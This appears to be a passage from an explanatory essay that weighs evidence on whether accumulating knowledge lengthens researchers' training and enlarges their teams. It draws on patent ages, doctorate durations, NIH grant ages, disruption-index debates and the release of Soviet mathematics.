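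Both findings could be correct, since Jones's data end in 1999 and the trend may have reversed afterwards. Kaltenberg and colleagues suggest two reasons why first patents might come earlier even if training is no shorter. The patent office may have lowered its standards, so inventors succeed with earlier and weaker applications. Teams have also grown, and because the dataset credits every member in full, a junior inventor can get a first patent by joining a large team.

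The growth of teams, which Jones expects as the burden of knowledge increases, makes age at first patent harder to interpret. If specialists need more partners, newcomers may join a team while still learning and get their first patent earlier, even though they must know more than their predecessors did before they can lead a project.

The comparison may also make recent inventors look younger than they are. It includes only people who obtained a second patent, and someone who obtained a first patent in 2015 had only about three years to do so. The recent group therefore contains a larger share of people who patent in quick succession. If these people also start young, the group's average age will be too low. The age data are also imperfect, since three or more sources agreed in only about 30 percent of cases.

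Another difficulty is that many people obtain their first patent long after they have finished training. Most repeat inventors born after 1959 obtained theirs in their late 20s or early 30s, but a substantial number did so in their 40s or later. *The age of invention*, a Brandeis University article about the same research, reports that 22 percent of first-time filers were over 50. Some of them may have had patents from before 1976, when the records begin. Others may have worked for decades before patenting anything, like an engineer who runs a factory for 20 years and then patents an improvement to its machines.

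### Time to a doctorate

Official statistics on doctorates are more complete. The US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) sponsors the *Survey of Earned Doctorates*, an annual census of everyone who receives a research doctorate from an American institution. The table, from NCSES's *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*, gives the median number of years between a bachelor's degree and a doctorate.

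| Field | 1974 | 1994 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All science and engineering | 7.3 | 9.3 | 8.0 |
| Biological and biomedical sciences | 7.0 | 8.8 | 7.9 |
| Physical sciences | 6.6 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| Mathematics and statistics | 7.0 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| Engineering | 7.7 | 9.0 | 7.4 |
| Psychology | 6.9 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
| Social sciences | 8.6 | 11.3 | 10.3 |

In science and engineering as a whole, the median time to a doctorate rose by two years between 1974 and 1994 and then fell by 1.3 years. Nearly all of the fall came before 2014, and the median has stayed at 8.0 years since. Mathematicians now take exactly as long as they did in 1974, and engineers take slightly less.

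These figures include any years that people spent working before graduate school. But the time from starting graduate school to finishing the doctorate also rose, from 6.4 years in 1974 to 7.7 in 1994, and then fell to 6.8 in 2024. Shorter breaks between degrees therefore cannot fully explain the fall since 1994. A shift toward subjects with shorter doctorates is not the main reason either, because the time from bachelor's degree to doctorate fell between 1994 and 2024 in all ten of the broad science and engineering fields that NCSES tracks.

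Scientists also finish their doctorates at a younger age than they did in 2003. The median age of people who earned science and engineering doctorates that year was 31.8, according to Hoffer and Welch's analysis for the National Science Foundation. By 2024 it was 30.7, according to NCSES's *Science and engineering research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*. The 2024 medians ranged from 29.3 in mathematics and the physical sciences to 34.4 in the health sciences, where many students have already worked for years.

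The fall in time to degree does not fit Jones's prediction of ever longer training. Even if knowledge stopped getting deeper in the 1990s, education should have lengthened under his model because American incomes have risen a good deal since 1994.

One possible explanation is that students have less freedom to choose the length of a doctorate than people in the model do. Universities and funders set requirements and decide how long to pay students, so they can shorten a degree even if the subject is no easier to master. Students may also cover less of their field, or learn some of it after they graduate.

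### From the doctorate to a first grant

If training had moved from graduate school to the years afterwards, we would expect more people to take postdocs or stay in them longer. NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities* gives the share of new graduates with a definite job or postdoc in the United States who take postdocs. Between 2004 and 2024, this share fell by 18 percentage points in the biological sciences and 12 in the physical sciences, the fields with the strongest tradition of postdocs, though it remained above half in both. It rose in six of the ten broad fields, with increases of 13 points in the health sciences and 12 in the social sciences.

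Postdocs have therefore become less common in some fields and more common in others, which does not suggest that training has generally moved to after the doctorate. But the figures measure how many people begin a postdoc, not how long they stay. If fewer biologists took postdocs but each spent longer in them, total training time could still have risen.

The figures also depend on the job market. Among new graduates who went straight into American jobs, the share who joined businesses more than doubled between 2004 and 2024. Some biologists who would once have taken a postdoc may have gone into industry, even if an academic career required as much training as before. Between 2023 and 2024, the share taking postdocs rose by seven percentage points in the biological sciences and eight in the physical sciences. Over the same period, the share of graduates with a definite job or postdoc fell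 in every science and engineering field, so some graduates probably took postdocs because they could not find permanent work.

The age at which scientists receive their first major grant reflects the whole period from school to independence. In the United States, the usual marker for medical researchers is the R01, the NIH's standard grant for a project that a scientist leads, or a similar award. NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (2026) gives a median age at first award of about 42 for each year from 2021 to 2025, and an average between 43 and 44. The median was 41 for scientists with a PhD, who received about three-quarters of the first awards, and between 43 and 45 for those with medical degrees.

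The average age at first grant rose from 35 in 1970 to 42 in 2007 and has gone up only slightly since. NIH describes the recent period as a plateau. The earlier rise was almost two years per decade, about three times as fast as the rise in age at first patent. Longer degrees probably explain only a small part of it. Biologists' time from bachelor's degree to doctorate grew by 1.8 years between 1974 and 1994, while the age at first grant rose by seven years over a longer period. Most of the additional delay must have come after the doctorate.

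The interval between finishing a doctorate and winning a first major NIH grant is now about ten years. The median biologist finishes a doctorate at 30, and the median PhD scientist who wins a first major NIH grant does so at 41. These figures describe different people, since today's grant winners graduated around a decade ago and few graduates ever win a grant. Even so, doctorates have become shorter since the 1990s, which should by now have made first-time grant winners about a year younger, but it has not. A longer wait between graduating and becoming independent seems to have offset the time they saved in graduate school.

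Scientists learn during these ten years, but they also wait for permanent jobs and write applications that fail. A shortage of jobs or grant money would therefore raise the age at first grant even if nobody had more to learn. NIH (2026) gives a median age of 40 for "early stage investigators", who finished their training within the past ten years and have not yet won a major grant. Because this category excludes anyone who has waited longer, its median age could stay low even while many other scientists were still waiting.

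The age at first grant also depends on the type of award. The median age at a first R01, not counting equivalent awards, was 43 in every year from 2021 to 2025. For the New Innovator Award (DP2), which NIH designed for early-career scientists and counts as equivalent to an R01, it was 37 or 38. If NIH gave more of its money through awards like this, the age at first grant would fall, even though scientists would have as much to learn as before.

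## Narrower expertise and larger teams

When a field's knowledge grows faster than researchers extend their training, each researcher masters a smaller share of it and needs more collaborators. Patents show specialization and team size more directly than they show length of training, because every patent lists its inventors and its technology category.

### Inventors since 1975

In Jones's data on 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999, the average number of inventors per patent rose 32 percent, from 1.70 to 2.25. The average rose in all 36 technology categories, for both American and foreign inventors, and for every type of patent owner. A shift toward fields that already had large teams therefore cannot be the main cause.

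Specialization is harder to observe because a patent does not record what its inventor knows. Jones measures it by how often inventors switch fields, meaning their next patent falls into a different one of 414 categories. He counts only solo inventors, who have to know the new field themselves. The patent office categorizes the invention, not each inventor, so a chemist who joined an electronics team would seem to have switched fields without learning any electronics.

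The records end in 1999, so someone who patented in 1975 had 24 years to patent again, but someone who patented in 1996 had only three. Inventors are more likely to switch fields when they go longer between patents, so later inventors would look more specialized simply because their slower follow-ups are missing. Jones therefore kept only pairs of patents in which the second application came within three years of the first and the patent office granted each within three years of its application. This restriction ends the series in 1993 and leaves out slower inventors, but about 70 percent of the people who applied for a successful patent in 1975 and obtained another by 1999 meet both conditions.

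Among the remaining solo inventors, the chance of switching fell by about 0.3 percentage points a year, or about 6 percent of its level per decade. It fell in 34 of the 36 categories, though the fall was statistically significant in only 20. People who still invent alone may have become less typical as teams spread, so this trend is only a rough guide to inventors in general.

Teams grew faster than the fall in switching might suggest. Suppose, as in the earlier example from Jones's model, that an idea is equally likely to need any share of a field. If teams average 1.70 inventors, each inventor has mastered 43 percent of the field; if they average 2.25, each has mastered 29 percent. Breadth would have fallen by a third in 24 years, while the chance of switching, at 6 percent a decade, would have fallen by only 14 percent. The two measures need not fall at the same rate, but the gap means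 that other causes may also have made teams larger.

### The cost of changing fields

Researchers who leave their specialty tend to do less influential work. Ryan Hill, Benjamin Jones and colleagues call this loss the "pivot penalty" and measured it in millions of papers and patents. For papers, they compared the journals that a new paper cites with those that its author's earlier papers cited, so a biologist who suddenly cites only economics journals has made the largest possible pivot. The further researchers moved, the less impact their new work had, and the penalty has grown over the past five decades. The burden of knowledge would produce this pattern, because a deeper field takes longer to learn, even for an expert in another.

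In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous referee praises the paper's data but suggests other explanations for the pivot penalty, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer to publish. If the benefits of a pivot appear only after several papers, the weak reception of the first one exaggerates the penalty. The referee also questions measuring pivots by journals instead of fields, since a researcher can start citing different journals without changing subject.

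The penalty may be compatible with the finding by Lin and colleagues that scientists who move between fields stay innovative for longer. Hill's group measured the impact of individual papers, while Lin's group followed whole careers and measured disruption. A scientist could lose citations with each move and still be more likely to produce something that displaces earlier work. Lin's group also found that generalists publish fewer papers a year, so moving often has a drawback on either measure.

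### Deep and shallow fields

Team size varies widely between fields. Jones found an average of 2.90 inventors on drug patents and 1.41 on patents for amusement devices. His model allows for such differences even though the average age at first patent is close to 29 in almost every field. The chance that a solo inventor switches fields also differs from field to field, but these differences are hard to interpret because some fields are defined more broadly than others.

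Drug research may have larger teams simply because it involves more laboratory work. To test whether depth matters, Jones measured how much knowledge lies behind each invention by the size of its patent's citation tree. The tree contains all the patents that the patent cites, all the patents those cite, and so on back to 1975. If a patent cites three others and each of these cites four more, the tree already contains 15 patents, provided none appears twice.

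A few citation trees are enormous, so Jones uses the logarithm of tree size to keep them from dominating the results. Trees also grow quickly as the patent records cover more years, so he compares each patent only with others from the same period.

Patents with larger trees have larger teams, and the relationship is steepest among the largest trees, where an increase of one standard deviation in tree size goes with about one extra inventor. The relationship also holds within technology categories, so it does not come only from differences between fields such as drugs and toys. Larger teams cite slightly fewer patents directly, so having more people to suggest citations does not explain their larger trees. Adjusting for the number of direct citations strengthens the relationship. Tree size has almost no connection with age at first patent. An increase of one standard deviation adds at most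 0.1 years.

The tree's main weakness is that it leaves out everything before 1975. A field with many recent inventions may therefore have a large tree even if its older knowledge is shallow. Solo inventors with large trees switch fields less often, which fits the model, but Jones gives this result little weight because people also have good reason to stay in a productive field. A thriving field may also have more money for large teams.

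Another weakness is that patent examiners, not inventors, add many of the citations. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) excludes these because they tend to identify competing technologies instead of ones the inventor built on. Applicants supplied only 53 percent of the citations in that paper's data, and records from before 2001 do not separate the two kinds, so Jones could not have removed the examiners' citations. Even a citation from the inventor does not show how long the earlier patent takes to understand, or whether a newcomer still needs to understand it. The tree can probably rank fields roughly by depth, but it can't show how much more there is to learn in one than in another.

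### Teams in science

Scientists have also moved toward teamwork, and the records for papers go back further. Jones, Wuchty and Uzzi (2008), in *Multi-university research teams*, found that collaborations between universities were the fastest-growing type of authorship in 4.2 million papers from three decades. The year before, the same three researchers had studied 19.9 million papers. Between 1955 and 2000, the average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5, with increases in 170 of 171 subfields. In the social sciences, the share of papers with more than one author rose from 17.5 to 51.5 percent. Even in mathematics it rose from 19 to 57 percent. In the arts and humanities, however, people still wrote over 90 percent of papers alone.

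The citation advantage of team papers also grew. In science and engineering, team papers received 1.7 times as many citations as solo papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. In the 1950s, a solo paper was more likely than a team paper to become one of the most cited. By 2000, a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least 1,000 citations. Excluding self-citations reduces the advantage only slightly, but larger teams also have more friends and colleagues who might cite their work.

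Teams have kept growing since then. In biomedicine, the average paper had 3.99 authors in 2000 and 6.25 in 2020, according to *Trends in Equal-Contribution Authorship* (2026). *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) reports an increase in computer science from 2.6 in 2000 to 4.6 in 2024. Astronomers mostly published alone until 1960, but their papers averaged about ten authors in 2025, according to *Demographics and growth of the astronomy and astrophysics community* (2026). The field now produces 0.3 papers per author each year, but because each paper has about ten authors, the average author appears on about three.

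Very large teams are still rare outside a few subjects. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* reports that, across six fields, the share of papers with more than 20 authors rose from 0.41 percent in 2010–2014 to 0.97 percent in 2023–2025. The share was highest in physics and astronomy, at 3.8 percent.

Inventors also work alone much less often than they used to. *Ideas and Firm Dynamics* (Kim, Olmstead-Rumsey and Wang, 2026) found that teams produced less than half of US patents in 1976 and more than 80 percent in 2018.

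The growth in team size has at least one recent exception. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026) reports that in the journal *PLOS ONE*, teams whose first author was not a native English speaker shrank from an average of 6.54 people in 2022 to 6.06 in 2025, while other teams stayed the same size. The decline coincided with the spread of AI writing tools.

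### What teams cost

Real teams, unlike those in Jones's model, have to meet, divide the work and settle disagreements, which becomes harder as they grow. A team of four has six pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, and a team of ten has 45.

The right partner may also work at another company. Kim and colleagues found that about 90 percent of team patents came from inventors at the same company. They consider this a minimum because they assigned each inventor to only one company per year. Inventors seldom work with people at other companies, so a specialist at a small company has few potential partners.

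Kim's group models this by assuming that some pairs of colleagues work together better than others, and that the company picks the best partner for each person. The more colleagues inventors have, the better their best match is likely to be, although each additional colleague helps less than the last. Large companies therefore benefit most as teamwork becomes more valuable. The concentration of inventors in large companies has in fact risen about six times as much as that of employees in general. Kim's group argues that this slows innovation elsewhere, because small companies create a disproportionate share of the knowledge that others later use.

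Teams also have to divide credit. Biomedical researchers increasingly mark two or more people as equal first authors, or share the role of corresponding author, who answers for the paper. But *Trends in Equal-Contribution Authorship* notes continuing doubts about whether employers treat such authors as equals in promotion decisions. If employers give most of the credit to the first person listed, the second of two equal authors would have been better off leading a smaller project.

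When expertise is narrow, some ideas may never occur to anyone. Suppose a treatment depends on one fact from immunology and another from materials science. A person who knows both might notice the connection. If two specialists know one fact each, neither has a reason to tell the other, and nobody will recruit a team to pursue an idea that nobody has had. This loss is hard to measure because there is no failed project to count.

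The growth of teams is mildly encouraging on this point because it suggests that specialists still have ideas they cannot carry out alone, but it does not show how many broader ideas they miss.

### Whether large teams are less original

If missed connections matter, large teams of specialists should produce less original work than their combined knowledge would suggest. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (*Nature*, 2019), Wu, Wang and Evans looked at more than 65 million papers, patents and pieces of software and found that large teams tend to develop existing ideas while small ones disrupt them.

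A work scores higher on the disruption index when later authors cite it without also citing what it built on. As team size increased from one person to 50, disruption fell by 70 percent for papers, 30 percent for patents and 50 percent for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5 percent by citations, but 72 percent more likely to write one in the top 5 percent by disruption.

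Large and small teams may attract different people and projects, but nearly two-thirds of the difference remained when Wu, Wang and Evans compared papers by the same scientist and adjusted for subject matter. They also measured how often papers cited combinations of journals that rarely appear together. Such combinations became more common until teams had eight to ten members, then declined, and in still larger teams were rarer than in solo papers. This fits the idea that unusual connections are easier to make when one person or a few people know both subjects.

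The authors suggest that large teams might also avoid risky projects because they need steady funding and regular successes to pay everyone. Their data partly support this. Among papers that acknowledged money from major government funders, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. Either funders prefer safe projects or applicants propose them, and in both cases keeping teams small would not be enough to make research more original.

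This finding depends on the disruption index, however. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that larger teams score lower mainly because they cite more references. Some critics attribute the apparent decline in disruption over time to the same flaw in the index. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their lists were as short as those of solo authors. When they recalculated the index, disruption rose with team size.

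This correction may go too far. Deleting a reference can hide a real predecessor and so raise a paper's score, and papers by larger teams lost the most references. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion changes which predecessors remain, and they treat the exercise as a diagnosis, not an estimate of the effect of team size.

They also propose a new index, which compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. On this index, average disruption rises from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for those with ten or more authors. They tested the index by checking how often it ranked an acclaimed paper above an ordinary one. It ranked papers that won Nobel Prizes higher about 98 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the original index.

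Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, reply that the new index gives high scores to almost all important papers, including ones that extend earlier work. (Lingfei Wu also led the study they are defending.) For a paper with N citations, the score against one reference is

d = (N − 2a) / (N + b)

where a is the number of later papers that cite both works and b is the number that cite only the reference. Suppose a paper has 100 citations and one of its references has 40. Even if every author who cites the reference also cites the paper, the score is (100 − 80)/100, or 0.2. A reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper can never produce a negative score. Most papers cite a few famous works and many obscure ones, so the obscure ones can push the average up.

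In 1995, for example, physicists produced a Bose–Einstein condensate, an unusual state of matter, from sodium atoms, shortly after another group had made one from rubidium. The sodium work earned a share of a Nobel Prize, but it extended the earlier result rather than replacing it. The sodium paper scores −0.55 on the original index and +0.61 on the new one. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers with negative scores on the original index, 106 have positive scores on the new one.

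The formula also tends to give higher scores to papers with more citations, and large teams' papers are cited more. This may help explain both the new index's success with prizewinning papers and its higher scores for large teams.

Lin, Yang and Wu then compared papers with the same number of references, which avoids deleting any. Teams were still more likely than solo authors to write papers in the bottom 5 percent of the original index, the ones that most clearly develop earlier work. But this does not show that teams write fewer papers in the top 5 percent, since large teams could produce more of both. There is fairly good evidence that large teams often extend existing work, but the evidence that they are worse at overturning it is much weaker than it looked in 2019.

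The mix of people in a team may matter more than its size. Lin and colleagues found that teams of generalists wrote more highly disruptive papers than teams of specialists, even when both drew on the same number of fields. If this holds, adding specialists does not fully replace people with broad knowledge, who are becoming rarer. This result also relies on the original disruption index, but differences in reference lists are less likely to explain it because both kinds of team cited the same number of fields.

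### Other reasons for larger teams

Researchers might work in larger teams even if they had no more to learn. Email, shared data and cheap travel make it easier to work with distant colleagues, which would help explain why collaborations between universities grew fastest. Expensive equipment is another reason, since many astronomers can use one telescope and all may expect to be named on the resulting papers. But equipment cannot explain much of the growth in team size in mathematics or economics. Having more scientists could also let them divide work more finely, though teams grew almost as fast in fields where the number of researchers rose slowly.

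Standards for authorship may also have loosened, so that people who would once have been thanked in a footnote are now listed as coauthors. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) finds that teams in two transportation journals grew sharply after 2018, to nearly six authors by 2024, as machine-learning papers appeared that listed several advisers and the people who had supplied the data. Some of these coauthors contribute knowledge that the rest of the team lacks, but others may contribute only money or supervision. Patents are less prone to this problem because the law defines who counts as an inventor, yet patent teams grew too.

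Easier communication is the most serious rival explanation because it could also lead researchers to specialize. If they can easily find and work with an expert in another subject, they have less reason to learn that subject themselves. Teams could then grow and expertise could narrow even if knowledge had not become deeper. But training should then have become shorter, whereas the age at first patent rose among the inventors in Jones's data. American doctorates have become shorter since the 1990s while teams have continued to grow, so easier communication may explain more of the recent growth than the earlier growth. The release of Soviet mathematics to Western researchers around 1990 offers a more direct test because it suddenly added more knowledge to some fields than to others.

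## Whether accumulated knowledge is the cause

Many things could make scientists train for longer, and many could make them specialize, but fewer could do both at once. Jones builds his main argument for the burden of knowledge on this. In *Age and Great Invention* he writes training time as

E = bD

where E is the number of years a person spends learning, not the cost of education as in his larger model. Depth, D, is therefore training time divided by breadth, or E/b. Nobody can measure depth directly, but economists can estimate how training and breadth have changed. If training lengthens by 10 percent while breadth falls by 6 percent, depth must have risen by about 17 percent, because 1.10/0.94 is 1.17.

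Jones's patent data allow a rough version of this calculation. The age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. For someone who starts learning at six and patents at 30, that adds nearly 3 percent to learning time. The chance of switching fields fell by 6 percent a decade, and if breadth fell equally fast, depth grew by about 9 percent a decade. But the growth of teams implied that breadth was falling by about 15 percent a decade, which would mean depth grew by about 21 percent. Depth rises by both measures, but the estimated rates differ widely.

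### What could break the inference

The equation assumes that a year of training always teaches the same amount. If students now learn 15 percent less per year than they used to, the 17 percent increase in depth disappears. Jones doubts that teaching has become so much less efficient, because he thinks technology should have made it more efficient and he finds little sign of slow or undirected study in laureates' biographies. If his great innovators started learning at six, they had spent about 17 years learning when they began their careers in 1900 and 25 years in 2000, so slower learning would explain the whole delay only if they learned about a third less per year.

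His reply is convincing for school and university, but less so for the years after a doctorate, when scientists spend some of their time waiting for jobs and grants. If E runs until a scientist's first major grant, these years count as training, even though scientists may learn little in many of them. The inference is therefore safer when E ends at the doctorate.

Breadth is also hard to measure. An inventor who stays in one field may know several others but have no reason to move. Specialists still need some knowledge from outside their specialty. Jones gives the example of a chemist who must understand valence and molecular structure whichever compounds she works on. If these shared foundations have grown, training will lengthen even for people who specialize narrowly.

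A combination of other causes could also make the inference wrong. Suppose employers demand longer training for its prestige, while email makes it easier to find a partner with different expertise. Training would lengthen and expertise would narrow even if depth did not change. Economists have therefore looked for events that interrupted training or suddenly changed how much there was to learn.

### Careers that the world wars interrupted

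Future scientists who happened to be between their first degree and their doctorate in 1914 or 1939 should have been about as talented as those who reached that stage in other years, but a war interrupted their training. Jones could date the first degrees of 68 percent of Nobel laureates. The First World War interrupted ten of these laureates between degrees, and the Second interrupted 66.

Both groups were about two years older than other laureates when they finished their doctorates, after Jones allowed for the general rise in age. The Second World War group also made their great achievements 2.3 to 2.7 years later. The delay in training therefore seems to have carried over fully into their research, although the margin of error allows for a delay of anywhere from almost zero to about five years. The First World War group's achievements came only about four months later, but ten people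 are too few to reveal even a delay of several years.

Jones also found that people who were between 20 and 25 during either war were much less likely to make a great discovery between 25 and 30, even though the war was over by then. They seem to have needed the training they had missed. If scientists reached their creative peak at a certain age regardless of training, these people should have caught up as soon as they returned to work.

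This is good evidence that training has to come before great work, but it does not show that scientists need more training now than in 1900, since they needed training then too. A rule that nobody could run a laboratory without a doctorate would also have delayed the people whose training the wars interrupted. The wars do not explain why innovators became older over the century, because the trend hardly changes when Jones accounts for them.

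### Physics in the quantum era

If accumulated knowledge delays scientists, they should start earlier when old knowledge stops mattering. Physics may have gone through such a period. Among physics laureates, the ages at doctorate and at great achievement both fell in the early twentieth century, reached their lowest point in the late 1920s and then rose. Chemistry and medicine had no similar dip.

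The dip coincided with the development of quantum mechanics. In 1900 Max Planck proposed that radiation comes in discrete packets of energy, and by the late 1920s physicists had a consistent theory to replace much of classical physics. Jones argues that during those years existing theory had failed and physicists were working on a small set of new puzzles, so a student could reach the frontier quickly. Once the new theory was established, knowledge began to accumulate again and physicists took longer to train.

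Jones and the economist Bruce Weinberg also examined this period in *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity* (2011), using data on 525 science laureates from 1901 to 2008. According to Live Science's *The Stroke of Genius Strikes Later in Modern Life*, the share of physics laureates who had done their prizewinning work by age 30 peaked at 31 percent in 1923, and the share who had done it by 40 peaked at 78 percent in 1934. The Kellogg School of Management (2011) reports that most laureates early in the century had earned their doctorates by 25, but by the end of the century almost none in physics or chemistry had.

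An aging population or a general demand for longer degrees should have affected chemists as well as physicists, so neither easily explains the dip in physicists' ages. A change in the type of research is a better alternative explanation. Theorists tend to do their best work younger than experimenters, and great contributions to physics were most likely to be theoretical in 1933. Scientific American's *Age for Nobel-Winning Work Rises* reports that Jones and Weinberg attribute some of the change in ages to a later shift from theory to experiment.

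The two peaks may also reflect one remarkable generation, since a physicist who was 28 in 1923 was 39 in 1934. Unusually gifted people would probably have earned their doctorates early as well. With only one such episode, it is hard to separate their talent from the state of their field. According to Scientific American, Jones and Weinberg predict that another scientific revolution might make great scientists younger again, and testing that prediction could help separate the two.

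Weinberg also suggests that young physicists may have done better partly because they had never learned the older theories, which is different from having less to learn. If old knowledge misleads people, a newcomer has an advantage over an expert even when both have time to learn everything.

### The release of Soviet mathematics

The Soviet Union was a world leader in mathematics, but its government restricted travel, foreign publication and contact with other countries, and few foreigners could read Russian. When these barriers fell around 1990, Western mathematicians suddenly had much more to learn. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when a Soviet colleague, Reshetikhin, told him that Soviet scientists had already done a lot of work on similar problems.

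Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, used this event to test the burden of knowledge. Soviet mathematicians had been much stronger in some subfields than in others, so the amount of new material varied by subfield. The study compares the three subfields with the highest ratio of Soviet to American papers, including Fourier analysis and partial differential equations, with the three with the lowest. It covers about 133,000 papers from 1970 to 2010 and excludes any with a Soviet author, because Western mathematicians could now also recruit Soviet partners.

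In the Soviet-rich subfields, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.34 before the Soviet collapse to 1.78 afterwards (33 percent). In the Soviet-poor subfields, it rose from 1.26 to 1.55 (23 percent). Teams grew about 8 percent more where more knowledge had arrived. Cheaper communication probably contributed in both groups, but there is no obvious reason why email should have helped a Soviet-rich subfield such as Fourier analysis more than a Soviet-poor one such as geometry, or why that difference should have begun in 1990.

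The difference between the two groups was stable from 1971 to 1990. It then widened, became statistically significant after about eight years and was still growing in 2010. A delay makes sense, because mathematicians who had already trained could keep their old specialties while new students had to choose what to learn. But a gap that keeps widening for 20 years could also reflect other changes in these subfields.

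Authors in the Soviet-rich subfields also became more specialized. Agrawal and colleagues counted the narrow topics each author had published on in the previous five years and found that this number fell by 7 percent relative to authors in Soviet-poor subfields. It fell by 6 percent among authors five years into their careers, but by only about 1 percent when the economists followed the same individuals over time. Most of the narrowing therefore came from changes in who was publishing, which fits the idea that newcomers adjust to a deeper field more than established researchers do.

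The main rival explanation for the increase in collaboration is competition. Soviet mathematicians emigrated along with their ideas and worked in the same subfields. Borjas and Doran (2012) found that American mathematicians whose research overlapped with that of the Soviets became less productive. More of these Americans moved to lower-quality institutions or stopped publishing, and they became less likely to write an outstanding paper. Mathematicians who feared for their jobs might have started to collaborate to spread their risk over more projects.

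To separate the two explanations, Agrawal and colleagues looked at Japanese journals, because there is no documented migration of Soviet mathematicians to Japan. Teams in these journals also grew about 7 percent more in Soviet-rich subfields. In the journals with less international standing, where Soviet emigrants were less likely to compete for space, the difference was about 10 percent. These results make competition less likely to be the whole explanation, although Japanese mathematicians still compete for jobs with people elsewhere.

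Western authors in Soviet-rich subfields also began to cite Soviet work more. In a sample of 1,012 papers from leading journals, their references to Soviet journals rose by about 0.4 per paper more than other authors' did, and the increase was largest among bigger teams. This suggests they were using the new knowledge, although they might have read their new competitors' work anyway.

The result is weaker when the comparison includes more of mathematics. The extra growth falls to about 4 percent when the ten most Soviet-rich subfields are compared with the other 23. When Agrawal and colleagues used the ranking of all 33 subfields instead of dividing them into groups, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The main comparison has only six subfields, so one or two unusual ones could strongly affect the result.

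The published version, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016), also reports that teams grew more in the subfields where the Soviets were strongest. This is the best evidence so far that new knowledge can cause researchers to work in larger teams. But the economists did not measure how long mathematicians trained, so they tested only part of Jones's account. Researchers may cope more easily with knowledge that accumulates gradually than with decades of work that arrives at once.

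### Mathematicians over 64 years

Mathematics is useful for testing the burden of knowledge even without a sudden shock, because mathematicians need little equipment and depend less on large grants than laboratory scientists do. In *The Burden of Knowledge in Mathematics*, Brendel and Schweitzer (2019) studied 48,851 researchers who published in ten leading journals over 64 years, using birth years from public sources. Over time, the age at which mathematicians first published in one of these journals rose, as did the number of coauthors per paper and the number of references in single-author papers.

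Counting references only in solo papers is sensible, since a larger team might cite more work just because it has more people to suggest it. But a longer reference list does not necessarily mean that the author had to learn more. Milojević (2012), in *How are academic age, productivity and collaboration related to citing behavior*, studied 213,756 articles in mathematics and four other fields and found that references per article rose steadily over 50 years. In some fields this was because articles had become longer. Online search also makes it easier to find a paper and cite it after reading only the relevant part.

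Competition could also explain the later age at first publication. If more mathematicians compete for space in the same ten journals, the average author will need more attempts and will be older when one succeeds. American mathematicians took as long to get from a bachelor's degree to a doctorate in 2024 as in 1974, so a longer degree cannot explain much of any delay between those years. They may learn more after the doctorate, or wait longer for a top journal to accept their work. Brendel and Schweitzer's results make expensive equipment an unlikely cause of the trends in mathematics, but do not rule out competition.

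### Credentials and signalling

Jones uses a simple model of training to compare explanations. Researchers choose the number of years E that maximizes their lifetime output. Their productivity depends on training, f(E), and on their natural ability and health at each age, g(a). They should keep training until

f′(E) ∫ g(a) da = f(E) g(E)

where the integral runs from the end of training to the end of life. The left side is what a little more training adds over the rest of a career. The right side is the output a researcher gives up by delaying.

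Suppose ability stays constant, a person has 60 years for learning and research, and productivity is the square root of the years spent learning beyond the basics. If the basics take no time, the best choice is 20 years of training. If the basics grow to take six years, the best choice is 24 years. Training lengthens by only four years because people cut the rest of their learning from 20 years to 18. The increase in training time can therefore understate how much more there is to learn.

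Other causes can lengthen training in the same model. Longer life expectancy gives people more time to benefit from training, though Jones doubts that this had much effect. People may also train longer because of what economists call signalling, where a qualification shows employers and funders a person's ability or commitment whether or not that person learned anything useful.

Most electrical engineers once stopped at a bachelor's degree, but by the end of the twentieth century doctorates were common. They may have had more to learn, or employers may have started asking for doctorates because more applicants had them. Laureates also earned their highest degree at different ages in different countries, which Jones takes as a sign that degree requirements differ. Some of the change over time could likewise come from new requirements rather than deeper knowledge.

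Jones considers whether scientists train longer because research has become more expensive and they need to build the reputation that wins grants. He replies that laureates in economics also became older, although they had little need for large grants. Ordinary economists show a similar pattern. *The Demographic and Research Styles of Economics Writing* (2025) finds that authors in three leading economics journals have grown older almost steadily since the 1960s, and that the number of authors per paper has risen.

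But economists compete for university jobs and for space in a few prestigious journals, so they may need a reputation even if they don't need a laboratory. Jones's reply therefore counts only against signalling to funders. A stronger objection to signalling is that competing for credentials gives people no obvious reason to specialize. A defender of signalling could answer that publishing a series of papers on one narrow topic is the quickest way to become known.

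### Grants, crowded job markets and academic decay

Grant systems that favor senior scientists would explain why researchers wait so long for their first major grant. A surplus of applicants would also explain the wait, because universities and funders can demand a longer record when they have more people to choose from. Borjas and Doran's study shows how much a crowded market can hurt researchers even when their subject has not become less interesting.

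Neither explanation fits the other trends as well as accumulated knowledge does. The age of physics laureates began rising around 1930, before the US government set up its large grant programs. Inventors in companies do not need an academic post or a research grant, yet their teams grew too.

Some critics combine these complaints into a broader theory of academic decay. They argue that grant applicants and reviewers form closed networks that reward the same aging researchers, that cautious funders prefer incremental, labor-intensive projects, and that universities add hurdles as more people apply. These conditions could explain older authors, narrower careers and larger teams even if researchers had no more to learn than before.

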